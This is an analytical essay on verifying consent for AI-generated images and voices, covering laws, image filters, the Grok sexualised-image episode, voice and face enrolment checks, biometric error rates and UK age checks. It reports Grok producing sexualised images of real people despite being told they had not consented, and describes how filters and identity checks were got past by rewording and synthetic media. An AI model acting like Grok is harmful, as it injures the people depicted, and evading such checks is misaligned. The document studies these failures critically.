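Criminal law can make *F* far larger than an account ban does. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publication is meant to cause harm or does so. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If a user considered a conviction as bad as losing $100,000, a one-in-1,000 chance of conviction would be enough to deter them if they stood to gain less than $100. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, which reduces the gain from posting them.

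The Act covers publishing and threats to publish, so a user who makes an intimate image and keeps it is outside its main offence. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to request one, unless the accused reasonably believed that the adult consented. A user accused under this law could not rely on the ticked box alone, since it only records what he said. If he had never asked his colleague, a specific declaration would count against him. Both laws are too new for a reliable estimate of *q*, and neither applies to a fake video of a fully clothed colleague giving a speech.

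Authorities have punished some misuse without relying on a provider's terms. NBC News' *AI can steal your voice* reports that federal regulators fined the political consultant behind the fake Biden robocalls $6 million. San Francisco's city attorney sued operators of websites that used modified open-weight models to make intimate images, and prosecutors have brought criminal cases over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. These cases show that *F* can be large, but they provide little evidence about *q* for an ordinary user, because the robocalls reached voters during a presidential primary and drew national attention, while a fake video of a colleague may circulate only in a private chat.

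Henderson and Lemley recommend that legislators define and restrict harmful uses by statute instead of leaving this to companies' terms. Such a statute would also help with the deterrence problem, since it can give the colleague her own claim even if the provider chooses not to sue. She would still have to find the video and identify its maker.

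## Can the model judge consent from the request?

The colleague can sue, and prosecutors can act, only after the video exists and someone has found it, whereas filters can block it before the user receives it. Filters cannot distinguish between requests that are identical except for consent, but many real requests contain clues about consent, and some users admit that the person in the photograph has not agreed.

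### What the filters catch

OpenAI's image generator filters the prompt, any uploaded picture and the finished image. In a test reported in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and got 3,112 images from them. An AI grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 of the images broke OpenAI's rules. The image filter would have caught 598 of those 685 and the prompt filter 529. Together they would have caught 658, or 96.1%. Without the prompt filter, 87 forbidden images would have got through instead of 27.

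In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws, the filters caught 87.5% of the forbidden images, a smaller share than in the ordinary mode. But the model often turned a forbidden request into a harmless one, so 6.7% of its images broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. In both modes, just under 1% of the images were forbidden ones that the filters missed.

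OpenAI breaks down the results for the newer ChatGPT Images 2.5 by subject. The Sunburst model produced a sexual image that the filters missed for 0.52% of the prompts designed to elicit one. The filters blocked 89.1% of these prompts, and the other 10.4% produced a harmless image. The failure rate was 1.64% in the catch-all category that includes compromising depictions of real people. Every prompt in these tests was meant to break the rules, so the results don't show how often the filters block permitted images.

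Neither system card describes a filter for consent itself. OpenAI's filters look for sexual content, compromising scenes and what it calls "potential malicious edits". These features often appear when consent is missing, but a person can also agree to an image that has all of them. A fake made without consent may have none of them, as with a dull speech attributed to the colleague.

### The spread of Grok's images

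Filters of this kind can still prevent a lot of abuse, as events on the social network X showed when they were missing or weak. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask the chatbot Grok to alter it, and Grok's public account would post the result under the original. Virginia states in a lawsuit that image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

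By late December many users were asking Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis. On 31 December Elon Musk, whose companies own X and Grok, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from then, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. It also described an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, had published an earlier analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh made an hourly count for Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

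| Estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | A Google model labelled 20,000 images; manual check of 100 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Count of images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 an hour were suggestive or "nudifying" |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models analysed 525,000 images; manual check of a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, sexualised women |
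| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images, scaled up | About 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised |

The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things. The Times counted only women and aimed to be conservative. CCDH included men and children, and treated swimwear as revealing clothing. It also estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. That figure is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

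All four estimates measure what the images showed, not whether anyone had consented. Musk's picture of himself could count as sexualised under CCDH's definition, although he presumably had no objection to it. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, which provide indirect evidence that most people using Grok on X were not responding to their own posts. Of these posts, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies, the user addressing Grok had not written the original post. Only about a quarter of the mentions asked for an image, so the proportion could be different for image requests.

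X knew both who had posted a photograph and who wanted to alter it, which most generators don't know. If they were different people, that was better evidence that consent was missing than the prompt alone, and the user couldn't remove it by rewording the request. It wasn't proof, because the person who posted the photograph might be a friend who had agreed to the edit.

### The January restrictions

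On 8 January 2026, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but whether a user pays has no bearing on whether the person in the photograph agreed. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. It accuses X of making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

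On 14 January X announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, this block applied worldwide, but the block on newly generated images of the same kind applied only where they were illegal.

AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, so most of the fall came before the announced block could have had much effect. The limit to paying users may have contributed, or X may have tightened its filters before the announcement.

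The block was incomplete. Grok's public account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still fulfilled those for leotards and one-piece swimsuits, Conger and colleagues reported. The block also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

A month later, Grok was still making sexualised images of real people on X when users asked. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou of Delft University of Technology collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and analysed 50,041 in which it had made an image. An open-weight model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 (3.05% of those analysed) a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. The 3.05% can't be compared with the 53% in AI Forensics' first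 sample, which covered anyone in minimal attire, whatever the user had asked for. The study also has no matching sample from before the restrictions, so it can't show how much they helped.

In the study by Fontana and colleagues, the remaining images were hard to block because many users asked for changes to clothing, fabric or pose that could look innocent on their own. Three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. A filter looking for nudity or explicit words would miss many of these requests. Fontana and colleagues recommend that filters consider the whole conversation together with the original photograph and the result. They also found that nine of the 839 users involved accounted for a fifth of the cases. Closing those nine accounts might have prevented these cases, though the owners could have opened new accounts.

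### The Reuters test

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on 3 February, describes a test of whether the Grok chatbot would take account of missing consent when told about it. Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women based in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented scenarios in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

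The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round, between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they said they would use the images to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a shy colleague had been abused as a child and definitely did not consent. Grok produced two images of him in a small bikini, covered in oil. It made more after the reporter wrote that the man had seen the pictures and was crying.

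The reporters ran a second round on 27 and 28 January, after asking X and xAI for comment. Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%), down from 82% in the first round. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance, and the companies did not say whether they had changed anything between rounds. Over both rounds, 24 prompts produced no sexualised image of the person, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it gave no answer, returned a generic error or showed a different person who appeared to be AI-generated.

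Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them declined. The reporters did not ask any system for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test provides no evidence about how Grok would have handled such requests.

### Ignored admissions and undetected lies

Grok failed in this test because it ignored information in the request. Providers can fix that, as the rivals' refusals show. They can train the model, or set a filter, to refuse an edit whenever the user says the person has not agreed. This would block very few permitted requests, because people who have consent rarely say they don't.

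The benefit is probably small too, since few users who lack consent will say so. If ten of the 200 violators in the earlier example admitted it, refusing them all would stop 5% of the violations. Some of the ten would then try again without mentioning it.

Detecting a false claim of consent is a different problem, which Reuters did not test. The reporters could have added a sentence to the same prompts claiming that the person had agreed. If ChatGPT had then produced the images, it would have been accepting a self-declaration, and if it had still refused, it would have been applying a content rule. Neither result would have shown that it could tell a true claim from a false one.

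The Reuters test itself included false statements about consent. The people in the photographs were the reporters running the test, so they had presumably agreed to take part, even though the prompts indicated otherwise. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama were right to refuse given the information they had, but they had no way to detect that the subjects were willing.

Fontana and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to infer consent from users' wording. Of the 1,526 confirmed requests, 57 came from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture, and 1,469 referred to someone else. The researchers considered most of the 1,469 likely to be non-consensual but concluded that they could not settle any individual case. Anyone can write "me" about a photograph of another person, and someone who writes "her" may have her permission. If a provider allowed only first-person requests,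 dishonest users could switch pronouns.

### What regulators are investigating

The official investigations mostly concern failures that providers can fix. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January to examine whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, and took proportionate steps to keep it from users. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

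Ofcom has less power over the standalone Grok service. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), published on 3 February, explains that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally covered by the Act only if they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. Ofcom therefore could not investigate standalone Grok's creation of illegal images. On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into X and xAI, which includes whether Grok had suitable safeguards against harmful images made from personal data.

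On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside the duties on protecting children without making a finding on them. It had found that accounts without a verified age could reach age-restricted pornography under certain conditions, but X fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The case remains open, and Ofcom has published no provisional decision against X. It said in October that it aimed to give a further update before the end of 2026.

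The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. That investigation was also still pending on 3 December, when the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle published her analysis of it, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, even though it was built into the platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

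The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued X, its parent company SpaceX and the Grok developer SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. The Virginia complaint alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Rankin reports that SpaceXSI told the Associated Press it had acted promptly to tighten protections once people found ways to misuse the tool. The suits are too recent for either court to have ruled on the allegations.

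### Banning sexualised edits

A provider that bans all sexualised edits of real people doesn't need to know whether those people consented, so a user gains nothing by lying about consent.

The Delft figures support a ban. If all 1,469 third-person requests lacked consent and all 57 first-person requests had it, a ban would have blocked about one permitted image for every 26 violations. If half of the third-person requests had consent, a ban would have blocked about 790 permitted images to stop about 730 violations. It would still be better than allowing everything if one violation did slightly more harm than one wrongful refusal. In the earlier example, a violation had to do 49 times as much harm. The Delft sample contained only requests that users were willing to make in public, so consent may be more common on private services.

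Some evidence suggests that such rules work. Researchers at the Centre for Information Resilience point out in *Grok'd* that large-scale abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana has been far less visible than abuse of Grok. ChatGPT filters unsafe prompts, and Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content. But the comparison favours both products because Grok's account posted its images publicly, and abuse in a private chat is harder to see.

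To enforce a ban, a provider must still recognise that a request involves a real person and a sexualised edit. The model in the Delft study flagged 1,117 conversations that the human reviewer then rejected. If X had blocked every flagged conversation, it would have blocked about 2.3% of the images that did not break the rule, and 42% of its blocks would have been mistakes. The researchers used the model as a sensitive first screen, so a provider could probably do better with a filter designed for blocking.

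People also disagree about these judgements. Three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations and reached substantial but imperfect agreement. They differed over whether a picture showed a real person, whether the people before and after the edit were the same, and whether the result was intimate. A precise definition can reduce such disagreements but leaves gaps, as with X's leotards. AI Forensics argues that harmful edits include removing a Muslim woman's hijab, which a filter for nudity or bikinis would miss.

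The main objection to a ban is that it overrides the choices of consenting adults. A woman couldn't edit her own holiday photograph to try on a bikini, and an artist couldn't make a nude self-portrait. Satirists would also lose some material. Politicians made up 5.3% of the people depicted in the Delft cases, and Donald Trump appeared in 20 conversations. Some of those images may have ridiculed a powerful man, which many people would defend even without his consent. A provider could leave more room for satire by banning only realistic images, so a cartoonist could still draw a president in a bunny suit.

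Banning realistic sexualised edits seems the better choice while providers can't reliably establish consent. The harm to an unwilling person can be severe, and a satirist usually has other ways to make the point. The law may also push providers towards a ban. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the EU's new ban on nudification tools has an exception for explicit consent. A provider that can't verify consent takes a risk by relying on that exception.

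The case is much weaker for ordinary images of real people, because most are probably made with consent and the rest usually do less harm. A provider that wants to allow these images and still enforce the condition needs to find out from the person depicted whether they consent.

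## Can the provider check with the person depicted?

A provider can ask the person depicted for consent by having them speak or appear on camera before it generates anything. Several voice companies already require this, and OpenAI built a similar process for faces into its Sora app. These checks use a short recording, so they depend on software that can tell who is in the recording and whether that person really made it.

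### Reading a statement aloud

OpenAI lets selected business customers create a synthetic voice from recordings of a real speaker. The speaker first records a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, stating that she owns the voice and consents to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic voice model. If she departs from the script, the upload fails. The customer then uploads a speech sample of up to 60 seconds, which the service rejects if it comes from a different speaker.

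The audio and video editor Descript needs only one recording. According to Descript's *Create a custom voice clone*, the speaker reads a statement that gives consent and then describes the Earth's mountains, oceans and cities, and Descript builds the clone from that reading. Because the clone copies the voice of whoever read the statement, Descript has no separate sample to compare. A speaker who can't record in the app can send the customer a recording instead.

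In Microsoft's personal voice service, the speaker states her own name and the name of the company that will use her voice. Microsoft checks that she is also the speaker in the voice samples. She says only that she is "aware" of the company's plan. For a related product, custom neural voice, Microsoft's *Limited Access* terms make customers warrant that they have the speaker's explicit written permission. That warranty is a self-declaration, but Microsoft also limits the product to customers and uses that it has approved.

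Google Cloud's guide *Chirp 3: Instant Custom Voice* describes Google's version, which takes a consent sentence and a voice sample, each up to ten seconds long. The guide tells customers to record both in the same surroundings but doesn't mention checking that the speakers match. If Google doesn't check, anyone could read the sentence in the colleague's place.

Speechify closed that gap in its programming interface in September 2026. Its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that business customers could previously send a speaker's name and email address as proof of consent. Now Speechify issues a single-use phrase that soon expires, the speaker reads it aloud, and software checks the words. According to Speechify's *API* notice, the software also compares the voice with the sample, so a customer can't read the phrase on the speaker's behalf. Speechify switched off the old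 method on 23 September, with less than its usual 12 months' notice, but didn't apply the change to existing clones. It announced these changes for the programming interface, not for the consumer products whose unchecked script the Consumer Federation of America had criticised.

ElevenLabs is stricter with its professional clones, which need at least 30 minutes of audio. Its *Professional Voice Cloning* says that users may clone only their own voices, even if another person agrees to be cloned. The colleague would have to open an account, verify her voice and then share the clone through a private link. Because she would then be the user, the provider could check directly that the voice is hers.

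### Live speech and copied speech

Suppose a man wants to clone his colleague's voice from a recording of a meeting, and the provider compares the voice in the recording with the voice reading a consent statement. He will fail the comparison if he reads the statement himself, but he will pass if he submits a replayed or synthetic version of her voice. To stop him, the provider also has to check that a live person is speaking.

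Consumer Reports found this weakness in the two stronger products in its 2025 test. Resemble AI required live audio for a first clone, but the testers got past this with recorded audio. IT Brew reports that the clone was not "compelling". Six months earlier, in *Our Commitment to Consent*, Resemble's chief executive, Ahmed (2024), had described software for confirming that the consenting speaker matched the voice data. Such software wouldn't have caught the testers, because the recording was of the employee they were cloning.

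Consumer Reports also noted that someone could use another cloning service to produce Descript's consent statement. NBC Miami still called Descript's safeguard "somewhat effective", because the statement is hard to fake any other way. Descript's rules forbid cloning from artificial audio, but the company can enforce them only if it recognises such audio.

Having the speaker read a new phrase for every clone protects against the reuse of old recordings better than a fixed sentence does. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from the AI platform Hugging Face, demonstrates this idea. A language model writes a consent statement that names the cloning model, along with a sentence on an everyday topic such as the weather. The speaker reads both into a microphone, and the system makes the clone from that recording. Hugging Face concedes that the design is "not foolproof", because a speech synthesizer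 can produce a new phrase as easily as an old one.

The statement recorded for Microsoft's service names the company that will use the voice, so another company would struggle to pass the recording off as permission for itself. OpenAI's statement names only OpenAI, so the recording doesn't identify which customer asked for it.

### Enrolling a face in Sora

Sora's characters feature, originally called cameo, began with a scan of the user's face. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, explains that a liveness check provided data for generating the person and confirmed her consent for friends to use her likeness. The app asked her to do things such as turn her head and say numbers.

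She then chose who could use the character, and she could change that choice later. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says she could also set preferences, such as having the character always wear a fedora. By March 2026, OpenAI also offered stricter settings that limited major changes to her appearance and kept her out of embarrassing situations. She could delete or report any video that included her, and blocking another user stopped that user from using her character.

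These controls covered more than a sentence about consent does, but OpenAI described no step where the colleague approved a prompt before Sora made the video. If she gave a friend access, she would see his draft only after Sora had made it.

Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, says it got past Sora's identity check within 24 hours of launch. In *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours*, its chief executive, Colman, writes that his researchers imitated executives and entertainers with synthetic video and audio, and that Sora accepted every attempt. Colman has a commercial interest in this result, and his article advertises Reality Defender's own software, which he says flagged all the fakes. He doesn't say how many attempts the researchers made. He also doesn't say how often the software wrongly flags genuine people, so the result doesn't show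 that it can tell them from fakes.

Still, in the reply Ostrovsky quotes, OpenAI did not deny the bypass. It said the researchers had built a "sophisticated deepfake system" and that the company was continually strengthening Sora. Colman thought the tools were within reach of "any smart 10th grader".

A false enrolment is worse than a single fake video because it also lets the impostor decide who may use the colleague's face. Sora shows drafts that use her face to him instead of her, and she may not even have an account.

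### People who never enrolled

Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces a joint statement by OpenAI, the actor Bryan Cranston, the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies. Sora 2 had generated Cranston's voice and likeness in some videos without his consent, even though OpenAI's policy had required people to opt in from the start. OpenAI expressed regret for these "unintentional generations" and strengthened its safeguards.

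The statement doesn't explain the technical cause. The model had probably learned Cranston's face and voice from its training data. If so, nobody needed to enrol him or upload a photograph, and even a perfect identity check would have made no difference.

An enrolment scheme therefore also needs to block depictions of anyone who hasn't enrolled. For famous people, a provider can look for names in prompts and compare faces in finished videos with those of public figures. The model is unlikely to have learned the colleague's face, so blocking uploaded pictures of real people would protect her from most users. Once Sora dropped its block and began accepting uploads on the user's word, a man could put her in a video without her having enrolled.

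### One threshold, two errors

Matching software gives two faces or voices a similarity score, and the provider chooses a threshold above which it treats them as the same person. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 60, the colleague will probably pass even with a cold or a cheap microphone, but so will some people who sound like her. Raising the threshold to 80 keeps out more of those people but also rejects her more often.

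The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors the check lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of rightful people it turns away. With the same software, a higher threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. Liveness checks, which score how likely it is that a live person is present, have the same trade-off. If only impostors count as forbidden users, the earlier measure *s* is one minus the false acceptance rate, and *b* is the false rejection rate.

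A single error rate therefore gives little information about a check. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, by Ngan, Grother and Hom, reports tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of liveness software that needs no special action from the user. According to *Understanding NIST FATE Presentation Attack Detection (PAD)* by Paravision, which sells such software, NIST makes the results comparable by fixing the false rejection rate at 1% and reporting how many attacks get through, then fixing the false acceptance rate at 1% and reporting how many genuine users fail.

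Better software can improve both rates. In tests of identity-document checks by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), one system turned away only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of false ones. Another did badly on both measures, turning away more than 97% of genuine documents and accepting more than 10% of false ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

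Allowing several attempts also changes the rates. ElevenLabs' *Create a perfect digital copy of your voice*, an older announcement, describes giving users five chances to read a prompt within ten seconds before they had to ask for a manual check. If an impostor has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, his chance of passing within five attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The real increase is probably smaller, because a fake that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. But rightful users sometimes need more than one attempt. ElevenLabs' current guide advises them to use the same equipment and speaking style as in their samples, since differences can make the check fail.

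### 100,000 enrolments

If 100,000 people try to enrol a face and 1% are impostors, the provider has to deal with 1,000 impostors and 99,000 people who are entitled to do so.

Recent DHS tests suggest that matching would be the easier part. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that DHS tested how well 16 companies' systems matched selfies to identity documents, using 1,632 volunteers. Ten systems met the minimum standards and five met stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Only Paravision met the most demanding goal, a false match rate below 0.01%, according to its own *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*. At a rate of 0.01%, an average of 0.1 impostors would get through if all 1,000 showed their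 own faces alongside someone else's photograph.

A skilled impostor would imitate the other person's face, so the liveness check matters more. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that liveness checks did far worse than matching in the DHS tests, though better than document checks. Paravision (2026) says that, among systems that required no action from the user, only its system met all the DHS minimum standards. The best system in the test, from Identy.io, accepted 0% of attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

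The table pairs Identy.io's 0% with an assumed false rejection rate of 1%, based on NIST's reference level. The second row sets both error rates at 1%. The last row is a pessimistic case because it uses the rates of the more lenient document check, and liveness checks generally did better.

| Case | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Impostors enrolled, of 1,000 | Rightful people turned away, of 99,000 |
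|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best liveness result in the DHS tests | 0% | 1% (assumed) | 0 | 990 |
| Both errors at NIST's reference level | 1% | 1% | 10 | 990 |
| Lenient document check in the DHS tests | 13.8% | 0.6% | 138 | 594 |

In the second row, the check also rejects 990 impostors, so half the people it rejects are genuine. A provider that banned everyone who failed would ban 990 people who had done nothing wrong. It would do better to offer everyone who fails another attempt or a human review.

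The number of false enrolments also understates the harm, because an impostor can reuse a likeness in any number of videos. If each of the 138 impostors in the last row made 50 videos, the check would have let through 6,900 forbidden videos. Checking every video would give the provider more chances to catch impostors, but a rightful user who made 50 videos would have to complete the check 50 times.

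An impostor could still succeed despite the 0% in the first row. If testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. The DHS tests measured presentation attacks, in which an impostor shows the camera something like a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. A system can do well on masks and still miss synthetic video that replaces the camera's own picture. Voice checks may have different error rates, but the guides from OpenAI, Microsoft and Speechify don't give any.

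A provider could look for false enrolments by comparing each new face with all the faces on file. If an impostor had already enrolled the colleague, the search should find that enrolment when she tried to enrol herself. But each search would involve many more comparisons than checking one face against one photograph. With 100,000 faces on file and a false match rate of 0.01%, each new person would match an average of ten strangers. The provider could require a closer match in these searches, but it would then miss more real duplicates.

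### Pressure, scope and withdrawal

Even if the check never accepted an impostor as the colleague, it would leave much of the consent condition unproved. Her voice would match just as well if a manager stood beside her while she read the statement, or made the recording a condition of her job. An explicit statement offers little protection against such pressure, though it offers some against deception because she hears what she is agreeing to.

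A provider could later contact the person depicted and let her cancel in private, but it would need her contact details. Speechify's old process collected the speaker's email address. The new one provides much better evidence that she spoke but doesn't collect her address, so Speechify may have no way to reach her except through the customer.

The scope of consent is a bigger gap for most users. OpenAI's consent sentence covers creating a voice model but not what the voice may say, and one recording can support several clones if the speaker makes several attempts. Microsoft restricts each custom neural voice to the uses it approved when the customer registered, so it at least has something to compare later use with. But the customer chooses those uses and Microsoft approves them, so the speaker's own limits may be narrower.

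Performers have negotiated more specific terms. Under SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Narrativ, a platform for AI-voiced advertisements, performers can opt out of categories of advertisements, and they receive pay and contributions to their health and retirement benefits. United Talent Agency has objected to the use of its clients' likenesses "without consent, credit or compensation" (MPR News, 2025). A recording of an actor agreeing to be cloned may not show whether he has been paid.

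Narrativ's categories and Sora's stricter settings turn part of a person's consent into content rules that apply only to her likeness. A filter can look for gambling advertisements or major changes to her appearance, though it can't tell whether she would mind a particular joke. This seems the most practical way to enforce the scope of her consent, provided she can state her limits in terms software can recognise. For anything else, the provider could ask her to approve each prompt, which would be reasonable for a fake endorsement but tiresome if a friend wanted 20 versions of a birthday greeting.

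Whether a provider can enforce a withdrawal of consent depends on where it keeps the likeness. OpenAI kept Sora characters on its own service, so it could stop new videos of anyone who revoked access. Descript says speakers can remove their voice clones or limit access to them. Under the SAG-AFTRA agreement, Narrativ must delete a performer's replica and the recordings used to make it when the performer leaves.

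Google's design makes it harder to withdraw consent. Google Cloud gives the customer the cloned voice as a long string of text, called a voice cloning key, to store. Several devices can use the key at once, and Google's guide describes no way for the speaker to cancel it. If the colleague withdrew her consent, she would have to rely on the customer to delete every copy. Google could solve this by checking each key against a list of withdrawn consents before generating speech.

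### Groups, children, the dead and the news

Consent is harder to check for a group photograph because everyone in it has to pass. If each of ten people has a 90% chance of completing a consent check, all ten complete it only 35% of the time. Even if everyone attempts the check, a false rejection rate of 1% per person would block 18% of groups of 20. The provider could instead animate only the people who have passed and replace the other faces with invented ones. This would suit a street scene better than a wedding, where it matters more who the other people are.

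A voice check can give the wrong result for children, because the person entitled to consent may not be the person whose voice is copied. If a mother reads the consent statement for her daughter, her voice won't match the daughter's samples. The daughter's voice will match, but she may be too young to consent. The provider would need separate evidence that the woman is the girl's parent, and perhaps that the other parent agrees. For voices that customers create from written descriptions, OpenAI avoids the problem by banning children's voices.

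A dead person can't take part in a liveness check, and Descript refuses to clone the dead. *OpenAI Tightens Sora Protections to Guard Likenesses and Voices* reports that OpenAI's opt-in policy for Sora applied to living people, and that the families of Robin Williams and George Carlin raised concerns. A provider could accept permission from an estate, but it would have to check legal documents instead of a face.

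Descript also refuses people who can't record its statement, including those who have lost their voices to illness. Hugging Face names people who can no longer speak among the main beneficiaries of voice cloning. They may have years of old recordings and the right to use them. Moving the threshold won't help them, because the check requires them to speak. A provider could let them consent on video by typing or signing, and compare their faces with old footage in which they speak.

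In journalism, a consent rule gives the subject of a story a veto. A broadcaster might want to use a synthetic voice to read out a politician's leaked messages, clearly labelled as a reconstruction, and the politician would have good reason to refuse. US law limits how far legislators can require consent for political speech. Ostrovsky reports that a federal judge struck down a California law on election deepfakes in August 2025, after X challenged it on free-speech grounds. California does require consent for digital replicas of performers, under a law signed in 2024, according to MPR News.

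A private provider can set stricter rules than a government could, but it may still want to allow such reporting. It could ask the broadcaster to use an actor or a voice that nobody would mistake for the politician's, which would usually be enough. If a report needs a realistic imitation, for example to show how convincing a scam can be, the provider could approve the news organisation in advance and review each project. Tests of consent checks would need similar treatment. Reality Defender used footage of real executives and entertainers to show that Sora's check could fail, and a consent rule without exceptions would have forbidden that test.

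## How often do people get past online age checks?

Laboratory tests measure how well a check resists prepared attacks, but not how many ordinary users will try to get past it. Age checks offer better evidence on this because millions of people now face them. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), UK users completed more than 69 million age checks on just 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

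### What UK law requires

The increase followed a change in the law. Since July 2025 the Online Safety Act has required services that let users share pornography, or material on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to keep children away from it. Sites that publish pornography themselves have had a similar duty since January 2025. Both kinds of service must use age assurance that is "highly effective" at telling whether a user is under 18. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, does not accept users' own statements of their age as meeting this standard.

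Four kinds of online age check are common. In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software compares the photo on the document with a new picture of the user's face. A credit card check relies on the card issuer, which has already established that the cardholder is an adult. In a face estimate, software guesses the user's age from a picture without identifying the user. A third-party app checks the user's age once and then confirms it to other services. Of the services in Ofcom's sample, 91% offered face estimates and 84% offered document checks. On the pornography services, face estimates made up 68% of completed checks.

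Ofcom found that 73% of users who completed a document check passed as adults, compared with 58% for face estimates and 40% for credit card checks. These figures don't show which method is most accurate, because testers need to know the users' true ages to measure accuracy. For example, the 58% pass rate for face estimates could be exactly right if 42% of the people who tried one were children.

### Errors near the age limit

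A face estimate can easily be wrong by a few years, so Ofcom recommends setting a "challenge age" above the legal limit. If the challenge age is 25, anyone who appears younger than 25 has to prove their age in another way.

Suppose the software's estimates follow a bell curve centred on the user's true age, with a standard deviation of three years. A simple cut-off at 18 would let through about 25% of 16-year-olds and wrongly reject 9% of 22-year-olds. A challenge age of 25 would let through only about one in 740 16-year-olds on the face estimate alone, but it would send 84% of 22-year-olds to a second check.

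Ofcom found several dating services using face estimates without a challenge age. Two of the four in its sample also had no liveness check, which made them more vulnerable to children holding up a picture of an adult. The four services later identified fewer than 0.04% of the users who completed a check as under 18. But a separate panel study found that 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online had visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, before the new duties began. The December figure is based on only 118 teenagers, and some visitors may have failed the check. However, visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, which suggests that some got in. The services have since begun adding challenge ages and liveness checks.

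The 0.04% counts only the children the services caught afterwards. A provider of AI video could likewise mistake a low number of complaints for proof that its consent check worked, because many of the people depicted will never see the videos.

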